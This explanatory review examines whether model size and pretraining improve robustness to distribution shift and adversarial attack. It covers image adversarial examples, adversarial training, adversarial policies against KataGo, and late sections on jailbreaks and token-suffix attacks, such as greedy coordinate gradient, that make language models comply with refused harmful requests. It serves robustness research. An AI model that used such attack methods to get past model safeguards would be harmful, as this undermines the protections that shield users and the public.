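# Does Scale Make AI Models More Robust? Evidence on Model Size, Pretraining and Resistance to Attack

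## What robustness means, and why scale was expected to bring it

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that should not affect the answer. High average accuracy does not guarantee it. An image classifier that matches human accuracy on a standard test may mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for anyone to notice, and a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may comply once a user appends the right string of odd-looking characters. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the problem in image classifiers in 2013. Researchers have since found versions of it in speech recognition, language models and game-playing programs, and they still lack a reliable defence.

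Many other weaknesses of neural networks shrank over the same years as developers made the networks bigger. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Adam Gleave (2024) noted that some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples had not solved the problem, while more compute and data had overcome other problems that had resisted a decade of research. Gleave wanted to know whether simple jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, would still work on the first models able to cause large-scale harm.

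Scale can mean the number of a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the amount of its training data, or the compute spent on training. Developers tend to increase all three together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. Much of the data and compute goes into pretraining, the training on a large general dataset that comes before developers adapt a model to a particular task.

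### Shifted inputs and attacked inputs

Suppose a classifier learned to recognize birds from clear daylight photographs, and its users then send it pictures taken in fog. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, but no attacker chose the difference.

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has deliberately altered or composed to make a model fail. For images, attackers usually adapt the method used to train the network. Training computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, explains that an attacker can instead compute the gradient for the pixels and change them in the direction that increases the loss. Some pixels become very slightly darker and others very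 slightly lighter. A picture of a bird still looks like a bird to a person, but the classifier confidently labels it as something absurd.

For text, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) gives the example of a spam email. The email is still spam after someone adds a few tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end, so a filter that then lets it through has made a mistake. The attacker has to find tokens that cause this mistake.

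Both examples depend on a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, what they know and how much compute they can use. The image attacker may alter each pixel by a tiny amount. The spammer may add ten tokens at the end, for example, and change nothing else. Either might be able to read the model's parameters, or only to send it inputs and see the outputs, and either might have a little compute or a lot. Real attackers don't keep to these limits. They rotate images, rephrase prompts and swap in synonyms, so robustness under one threat model may be a poor guide to robustness under another.

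Shift and attack need separate treatment because an attacker searches for a classifier's weak spots, while a natural change such as fog occurs independently of them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Its boundary was nevertheless in the wrong place along most axes, so there were points it would misclassify. Random sampling almost never finds these points, but an attacker can search for them directly and needs to find only one to succeed.

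### Counting failures

The usual measure of robustness for language models is the attack success rate. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) define it as the share of cases handled correctly before an attack that the model gets wrong afterwards.

The attack success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. If a filter sorts 900 of 1,000 emails correctly, and then gets 180 of those 900 wrong when an attacker adds a suffix to each, the rate is 180/900, or 20%. For a weaker filter that sorts only 600 correctly and gets 120 of those wrong after the attack, the rate is also 20%. Counting all wrong answers after the attack would give 280 for the first filter and 520 for the second, so the weaker filter would look almost twice as fragile.

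This mistake would invalidate a study of scale, because larger models are generally more skilled, and their extra skill would show up in the raw count as robustness. Howe and colleagues tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on refusing harmful requests. Before any attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter model refused about 56% of them and the 14-billion-parameter model about 98%. The researchers therefore attacked only requests that a model had already refused, and used another language model to judge whether it then gave in.

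Work on images more often reports accuracy under attack, which is easy to convert to an attack success rate. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) cites DiffPure, then a leading defence, which scored 74% on ordinary images from the ImageNet benchmark and 43% on attacked ones. The attack therefore succeeded on 31 of every 74 images that had been classified correctly, or about 42%.

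The attack success rate is also meaningful only if the attack leaves the right answer unchanged. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks to guarantee this and checked samples by hand in the others. A low rate shows only that one attack with one budget rarely succeeded, and many defences have held up only until someone made a serious effort to break them.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: training a model on attacked examples, regenerated against the current model as training proceeds. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its best-known formulation:

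$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters and *L* the loss. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and ε is the largest change the threat model allows. The inner part (max) looks for the allowed change that does the most damage. The outer part (min) adjusts the parameters so that the average loss on these worst cases falls. In practice the procedure for images runs as follows:

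1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move the pixels of each image a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If the total change now exceeds ε, pull it back to the nearest allowed change. Repeat several times.
3. Update the model's parameters on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, since the update may have closed the old weaknesses and opened others.

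Step 2 makes the method expensive, as every update now requires a small attack of its own.

Text needs a different inner step because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount. In greedy coordinate gradient, the method Howe and colleagues used most, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens, tries them, keeps the best and repeats the process. In Gleave's account, the outer loop attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to the training set, trains on a mixture of attacked and clean examples, and repeats. Without the clean examples, the model loses its ability to perform its original task.

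Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way, and their attacks did little until the permitted changes were large enough to alter what a person would see, for instance by erasing part of the loop of a 9 to leave a 4 or a 7. For this training to succeed, the model generally had to be larger than ordinary classification requires. The model has to classify correctly every input in a neighbourhood around each image, and separating those neighbourhoods takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points.

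In 2018, two AI alignment researchers were already disagreeing about whether more capacity could make networks fully robust, in an exchange reproduced in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to retain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical but get the wrong label, and thought no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a bigger network than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough capacity and data. He was relying on scale combined with a defence, while a more ambitious hope was that scale alone might be enough.

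### The blessings of scale

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest case for that hope in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That language model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen used the phrase "blessings of scale" for the observation that networks become more stable and generalize better when developers simply make them larger and train them on more data and harder problems.

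The explanation starts from the idea that a big network contains a vast number of sub-models, each a different way of fitting the data. Some memorize pieces of the training set or rely on superficial features. Training finds these first because they are the easiest to represent, which Branwen summarizes as "neural nets are lazy". If the network is small, or the data is limited or uniform, training ends with one of these sub-models, which scores well but has not learned the underlying task.

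Arithmetic is an example of how scale changes this. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums as a lookup table in the space that a general method of addition would take up, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. Unlike the general method, the table has to grow with the number of examples, so with enough examples the general method becomes the simplest way to predict the data. Branwen saw the same pattern in video games, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

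If attackers exploit shortcuts, a model that has outgrown its shortcuts should be more robust. Branwen asserted this but did not demonstrate it, and the essay reports no attack on a model of any size. Its main evidence, GPT-3's falling prediction error and new abilities, concerns average performance on text that nobody had tampered with. Branwen lists robustness among the things that improve with more and harder tasks, and remarks, with citations, that large image classifiers "robustify". Branwen also asks in a footnote whether the continuing gains of such classifiers on new tasks might reflect "more adversarial robustness".

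Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation for adversarial inputs, which would invalidate this step of the argument. They argued that these inputs exploit patterns that predict the label but are too fine for people to notice. They trained a model only on attacked images, such as birds altered to register as bicycles and labelled as bicycles, and it classified ordinary photographs well. The fine patterns must therefore have carried real information. If so, they are not shortcuts that fail on a large enough dataset, and more data of the same kind would not train a network to ignore them.

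### The case of Go

Go was an early test of whether great skill makes an AI system robust. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. Under their threat model, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters, and could only make legal moves during games.

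Researchers trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo, solely to beat it. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which a sceptic could attribute to the scoring rules. The researchers fixed that weakness and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to leave a large circular group of its stones open to capture. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the adversaries played poorly in general and lost to amateurs. Human experts could learn the capturing strategy and use it themselves.

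Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, since KataGo had learned by playing against itself and every game is against an opponent looking for weaknesses. *Beyond the Board*, a follow-up study, examines three defences: two forms of adversarial training and a change of network architecture. The adversarial training stopped the original circular attack, but new attacks, which required more compute, beat all three defences.

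Wang and colleagues did not compare small and large versions of KataGo, so their result leaves open the effect of size. Branwen raised this online in late 2022 with the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who had cited attacks on Go programs as a sign that adversarial robustness does not automatically come with scale. "I don't think we know that," Branwen answered, arguing that KataGo was tiny next to a language model, that hardly anyone had studied how robustness scales, and that the few existing results suggested it improves with size. Branwen also cited a theory that networks far larger than those of the day would be sufficient for robustness, and perhaps necessary. If they are necessary, the long run of broken defences might mean only that small networks cannot be defended.

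Barak replied that failure in small models is no evidence of success in large ones, and pointed to plots comparing many image classifiers. Rohan Taori and colleagues had made this kind of comparison systematic with their ImageNet testbed. On naturally shifted images, classifiers with more training data did better than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. On attacked images, they mostly did worse than it would suggest, and adversarial training helped far more than extra data. Barak's argument is the stronger of the two because it rests on side-by-side measurements of robustness to natural shifts and to attacks. But Barak acknowledged that the plots vary the amount of data, while Branwen was talking mainly about model size, so he had to assume that the two have similar effects.

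Branwen later partly conceded the point. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) describes adversarial examples as still "as powerful as ever on standard NN models" and proposes a different way of training very large networks that might make them immune, though Branwen rated the proposal unlikely to be right.

### What the argument predicts

The "blessings of scale" argument can hold for one problem and fail for another. It predicts that models with larger and more varied pretraining will lose less accuracy on shifted data, and that the gain will exceed what their better ordinary accuracy explains. Barak and Branwen did not disagree about this.

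For attacks on undefended models, the prediction is much bolder. The attack success rate should fall across a wide range of tasks as parameters or pretraining data increase, even without any training against attacks. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about the fine patterns, it should fall only slightly or not at all.

Christiano's version is that adversarially trained models should be harder to break if they have more parameters and data. A fair test has to count both the defender's and the attacker's compute, because a larger model takes more compute at every training step, and an attacker can respond to a stronger defence by searching for longer.

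## What pretraining and broader data do

In 2018 Kaiming He and colleagues reported that image models trained from scratch, with random initial parameters, caught up with pretrained ones if trained for long enough. On COCO, a dataset for locating objects in photographs, this held even with 10% of the training data. They concluded that pretraining saved time but did not produce a more accurate model. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted this for accuracy on clean images but tested whether pretraining improved robustness and uncertainty estimates.

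### Attacked images and wrong labels

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 tiny colour photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. The attacker could change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One network trained adversarially from scratch for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. A second network of the same design first trained adversarially on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to CIFAR's size. It then needed only five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, or further training, on the CIFAR images. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

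| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Clean accuracy barely changed, as He and colleagues would have predicted, but accuracy under attack rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from about 48% to 34%.

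The likely reason is a shortage of data. The network trained from scratch classified all of its attacked training images correctly but only 45.8% of the attacked test images, so its resistance to attack was largely overfitted to the training images. More images helped even when they showed different kinds of objects. In a check with smaller networks, removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point.

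This is weaker support for the "blessings of scale" than it looks. The gain under attack required adversarial pretraining with attacks that counted any wrong label as a success. Pretraining on clean images, or against attacks aimed at one chosen wrong label, produced no substantial robustness. The two networks in the table were also the same size, so we can't use the comparison to judge the effect of parameter count.

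Ordinary pretraining was enough for problems that involve no attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced training labels with random wrong ones at 11 levels, from none to all of the labels, and summarized the test error across all levels in one figure. Pretraining cut this figure from 28.7 to 15.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4 to 39.1 on CIFAR-100. Longer training from scratch could not match that, because the network eventually memorizes the false labels. A pretrained network needs only brief fine-tuning, which can end before the network memorizes them.

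Pretrained networks' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. The typical gap between the two fell from 6.4 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 13.3 to 3.6 on CIFAR-100. Low confidence can also help identify images unlike any in the training data. On CIFAR-100, the chance that an unfamiliar image received lower confidence than a familiar one rose from 69% to 83% with pretraining.

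### Text from an unfamiliar source

A year later, in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied distribution shift in text. They compared pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with older methods such as LSTMs, which process a text word by word. They trained each model to do a task on one kind of text, then tested it on another kind. For example, they might train a model to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews using critics' one-line verdicts, then test it on long reviews by ordinary viewers.

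The transformers' scores fell much less. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% on the unfamiliar kind of text, while the score of RoBERTa, a transformer, rose slightly. A version of BERT, another transformer, was trained on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on such calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

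Size did not explain the difference. Larger versions of BERT and the related ALBERT lost as much under shift as smaller ones, although earlier work on images had found that bigger models lost less. The BERT and ALBERT models are all tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones. More varied pretraining data seemed to help, since RoBERTa was pretrained on a larger and more diverse collection of text than the large BERT and was more robust. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, was trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT, but models built on it were less robust.

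### Robustness beyond accuracy

A model that does better on shifted data may simply be a better model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to remove this effect. They called the remainder effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on ordinary test data, and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data. The function β predicts the shifted accuracy of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. To estimate β, the researchers plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for many standard models, rescaled both axes, and fitted a line.

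Suppose, as an invented example, that standard models scoring 70% on ordinary images average 56% on shifted ones, and those scoring 80% average 68%. A developer who improves a model from 70% and 56% to 80% and 68% gains 12 points on shifted images, but the model's effective robustness is still zero. A model with 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 5 points. Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse on shifted images. If a defence takes a model from 80% and 68% down to 70% and 60%, the model's effective robustness rises from zero to 4 points, although its shifted accuracy falls by 8 points. For this reason Taori and colleagues also reported the change in shifted accuracy, which they called relative robustness.

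One study tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. Some of the tests used artificially altered images, and others used unaltered photographs from a different source. For ImageNetV2, for instance, researchers had collected new test pictures by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy still dropped. A classifier's accuracy on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2. Eighty-six of the classifiers had some feature meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or specially altered training images, but most of these did about as well on the unaltered photographs as their original accuracy predicted.

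Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains were small. On the new test sets, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. One network trained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images, gained 1.1 points, while another had slightly negative effective robustness. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data narrowed the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

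More data of the same kind did not improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Reducing the number of classes gave the same result. The benefit of broader data therefore seems to come from variety outside the original dataset, though the researchers noted that extra images might begin to matter only above ImageNet's size.

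Across the non-standard models, effective robustness under pixel attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness to the natural shift in ImageNetV2. Adversarial training did help with one natural shift, the small changes between neighbouring video frames, raising effective robustness by 6.7 points on one of two test sets. But it lowered ordinary accuracy so much that the defended networks classified fewer of the shifted frames correctly than undefended ones did.

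### CLIP, and what fine-tuning takes away

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, was a much larger exception to the line. OpenAI trained it to match images with their captions, using about 400 million pairs from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". When used this way, which researchers call zero-shot, it did far better on shifted images than its accuracy on ordinary images predicted.

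CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, captions, training objective and zero-shot use. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) examined these possible causes and identified the diversity of the training data as the main source of CLIP's robustness. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues had earlier put more weight on zero-shot use in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). They tested BiT, an image classifier trained on JFT without captions, and matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's so that it could be used zero-shot. BiT had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. They took this as a sign that zero-shot use plays a significant part in CLIP's robustness. The two explanations are compatible, since JFT is also a large and varied collection.

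However, most developers fine-tune a pretrained model before using it. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning and found that it rose and then faded. By the end, it was gone on ImageNetV2, but some remained on two other natural shifts (objects in unusual scenes, and artistic renderings such as paintings and sculptures). Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage. CLIP also lost its advantage over the line once researchers had trained a final layer for it on ImageNet.

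Fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, but accuracy rose faster on the ordinary ones until the models were back on the line. The models still lost a real advantage. At its peak, the best of them correctly classified 10% of the images that no standard model got right. The researchers tried several ways to keep the advantage, such as mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data to reduce forgetting. With this method, the network had 63% accuracy on its pretraining task instead of 39%, but it kept no more effective robustness.

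In these experiments, effective robustness also peaked higher in models with more parameters and in those with larger and more diverse pretraining data. A bigger model may therefore have more effective robustness to lose, and a developer who fine-tunes it fully may see little of that advantage.

### Generalization or familiarity

Web-scale training makes robustness tests harder to interpret. ImageNet-C, long the standard test of robustness to distortion, adds blur, noise, fog and compression damage to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were new to a network trained only on clean pictures, but datasets scraped from the web contain many blurred and badly compressed images. A high score may therefore only show that the model's training data included similar distortions.

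To settle this, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built LAION-C, a test named after the LAION web collections. They designed six distortions so artificial that they should almost never occur online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other, smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and the task is to sort the pictures into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat or chair. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION images, while ImageNet-C is about 40.

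LAION-C tested 58 models on new distortions, which lowered their accuracy. One large model, pretrained on two billion captioned images, scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures but only 45% on mosaics and 25% on pictures with stickers. Scores on the older ImageNet-C test had clustered near the top, while scores on LAION-C varied widely between models. Some of the apparent robustness on ImageNet-C was therefore probably familiarity with its kinds of distortion.

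But 19 people took the same test in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best of them. Models and people scored about the same on mosaics, vertical lines and a "glitch" effect, though people did better than every model on the most intense vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because it sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people, and the people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. Still, people had outperformed models by a wide margin on distorted images only a few years earlier. Familiarity with the distortions cannot explain this progress, so some of the gain from recent training must be real generalization. Li and colleagues also found that models and people made mistakes on different pictures, which suggests that they rely on different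 cues.

### Thirteen points per tenfold size

None of these studies was designed to put a number on parameters. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attempted it with 36 image models, trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured each model's attack success rate, averaged over six categories of altered image, and fitted it against the number of parameters *N*:

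$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

The rate is thus 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. The formula gives about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. In a separate fit against the number of training images, the rate falls by only 3.2 points for each tenfold increase.

Despite its title, the paper mostly provides evidence about distribution shift. The six categories are random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, pasted-in objects, the ImageNet-C distortions and the artistic renderings mentioned above. None of them uses a model's gradient to find its weak spots, and the paper leaves such attacks to future work. Most of the altered images are the same for every model, so the fit can't be used to predict how well models resist deliberate attacks.

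It is also hard to credit the 13 points to size alone, because size and data had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. When the researchers fitted the two together, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 12.5 points and a tenfold increase in data with only 0.5, but this separation is fragile with 36 models that also differ in design and training method. DINOv2 allows a cleaner comparison because its four models all learned from the same 142 million carefully selected images. The larger ones failed less often, and the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, had the lowest failure rate of all 36 models at 10.3%. One SigLIP model came close after training on about 155 times as many images, so careful selection seems able to make up for having far fewer images.

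The attack success rate can also fall while effective robustness stays at zero. On the line Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, a classifier with 70% ordinary accuracy loses about 18% of its correct answers under the shift, and one with 80% loses about 14%. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect only better classification.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people, and the models compared less favorably with humans than models did on LAION-C. The participants viewed masked pictures from ten easily distinguished classes, without a time limit. They stayed above 93% accuracy at every mask strength and beat all five models in the comparison. Under the strongest mask, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognized.

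### Radiology, tables and satellites

Studies from the summer and autumn of 2026 examined the question on data other than everyday photographs, and their results differ by field. In the radiology paper *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. They then fine-tuned a model to outline organs or diseased tissue in one dataset and tested it on another, with different hospitals, scanners and patients. They scored it with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one and is 100 when the two match exactly.

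Across seven such transfers, the better of their two models scored 74.9 on shifted data, and a model trained from scratch scored 70.4. Most of this 4.5-point gain came from better performance in general. The pretrained model kept 88.8% of its ordinary score under shift, and the model trained from scratch kept 87.4%. If the pretrained model had kept only 87.4% of its ordinary score of 84.4, it would still have scored about 73.8 on shifted data, so only about one point of the gain reflects a smaller proportional loss. The full gain still matters to a hospital, whatever its source. Harsy and colleagues did not train versions with less data or fewer parameters, so they could not tell whether scale, variety or careful selection of the scans was responsible. Merlin, an earlier pretrained model, scored 70.5 on the same shifted data, almost the same as the model trained from scratch.

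For tabular data (spreadsheet-like records of people or transactions), the evidence is thinner and less favourable. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models on predicting loan repayment, raised lead levels in children's blood, and voter turnout. Each test used a different population from the one that supplied the examples. For voter turnout, the models received examples from the rest of the United States and had to predict turnout in the South. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Every model scored lower when the population changed. Models pretrained on real tables had the highest scores, but their scores fell by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained only on artificial tables.

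That comparison covers only the kind of pretraining data, since every model in the study was pretrained. Its grouping is also doubtful, because the paper puts TabFM in the "real" group but elsewhere describes it as trained on hundreds of millions of artificial tables. The results show no sign that pretraining on real data reduces the loss under shift, but they cannot rule out a benefit from pretraining itself.

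In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether models handle degraded satellite images better when they are pretrained on similar images. They compared eight models pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on everyday photographs, mostly from ImageNet. They left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a small final layer for each task. The two groups were nearly equal on clean images, with average accuracies of 84.7% and 83.9%. They then simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy over all the models fell from 84% to 34%, and satellite pretraining gave no more stability than ImageNet pretraining. Satellite pretraining also had a drawback, because those models stayed more confident as their accuracy fell sharply.

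Simulated cloud only approximates real conditions, but Lehmann and colleagues cite a matching result from EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and date. Eight satellite models were no more robust on it than models pretrained on ImageNet or trained with full supervision, and all of them lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance.

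## How model size and adversarial training combine

Ordinary pretraining did little against deliberate attacks. Paul Christiano's more modest hope is that a model trained against attacks will resist them better if it also has more parameters and data. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on small images, and since 2024 they have also tested it on language models.

### Image classifiers

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They varied the number of parameters (from 36 to 266 million), the length of training, the strength of the training attacks, and whether they added a million computer-generated images to the real ones. They then fitted a curve to the best accuracy under attack at each level of training compute. On this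 curve, accuracy grows as compute to the power 0.01, so a hundred times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.05, for example from 57% to about 60%.

Networks that also learned from the synthetic images gained more from extra compute. The team ran each recipe once and could not reproduce a published accuracy of 63.6% under attack, reaching only 59.9%, so the exponent probably reflects these particular recipes more than adversarial training in general.

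Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more synthetic data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the results with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

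*L* is the loss on test images, combining the loss on ordinary and attacked versions. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, which shrinks as *N* grows at a rate that depends on α. The second is the loss from having too few training images. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. The researchers estimated the constants from their training runs, and let *B* and *E* vary with the quality of the synthetic images. By their estimate, *E* would be 0.56 with one of their best image generators and 0.48 with a perfect one.

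Adding parameters does not change the second term, so a developer should increase both *N* and *D*. According to the fit, the number of parameters and the number of images should each roughly triple for every tenfold increase in compute. By this standard, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. It reached 70.7% accuracy under attack, while a network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.6%.

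Bartoldson and colleagues then used more compute and set a record of 73.7% accuracy under attack, with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary images. This corresponds to an attack success rate of about 21%, the measure used for language models.

### The ceiling near 90%

The same fit implies that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record network took a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, about a billion times less. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be off by a factor of a thousand, but even if the requirement were a thousand times lower, it would still be about a million times what the record network used. With these methods, nobody can supply the capacity and data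 that Christiano had in mind, even for small images in only ten classes.

Human accuracy on these attacked images was also about 90%. The record network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team labelled those images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

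People fall short because the attack sometimes changes what the picture shows, as also happened with Madry and colleagues' handwritten digits. Using GPT-4 as a fourth rater, the team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, the altered picture clearly showed something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest of the 727 images showed nothing recognizable.

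The agreement between the fitted ceiling and human accuracy is suggestive, but it is based on three raters and one dataset. Invalid images explain why a perfect score is impossible, but not why the network does worse than people. Without those images, the network scored 79.5% and people scored 96.5%, the same 17-point gap as before.

The record has moved little since. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, in July 2026. The most robust of the 98 networks listed for this test dated from 2024 and had 75.3% accuracy under attack. Its last 1.6 points came from *MeanSparse* (2024), not from scale. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues took the finished network of Bartoldson and colleagues and, without retraining it, flattened small fluctuations in its internal signals, which they argue the network hardly needs but attackers exploit.

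Robust networks are also still less accurate on unaltered images. The record network classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier. Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

### Language models without a defence

FAR.AI carried out the most extensive study of size and robustness in language models. The first version, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), covered four classification tasks and one family of models. The final version, published at the ICML conference in July 2025, covers six classification tasks and one test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

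Most of the models are from the Pythia family and have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same procedure, so they differ mainly in size. The others are Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For the classification tasks, the researchers fine-tuned each model to identify spam, judge whether a film review is favourable, check whether two passwords match, compare the lengths of two words, or decide which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful or less harmful.

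The attacker could add a short string of tokens to the text, chosen by one of three methods. The first and strongest needs access to the model's parameters. The other two need only the model's outputs. The second uses much less compute than the first, and the third makes up to 1,280 random guesses.

When models had no defence, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% for the smallest models to under 20% for the largest. On spam, one model did worse than another that was a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference on the word-length task.

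Much of this unevenness seems to be due to chance. Attack success changed a great deal when the researchers fine-tuned from a slightly earlier snapshot of the same pretrained model or used different random starting values. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's summary of the first version, reports that this variation can outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. Its explanation is that training can reach many different solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, but only some of them also resist attack, and ordinary training doesn't favour those. Pythia's developers also pretrained each size only once, so a difference between two neighbouring sizes may be due to chance.

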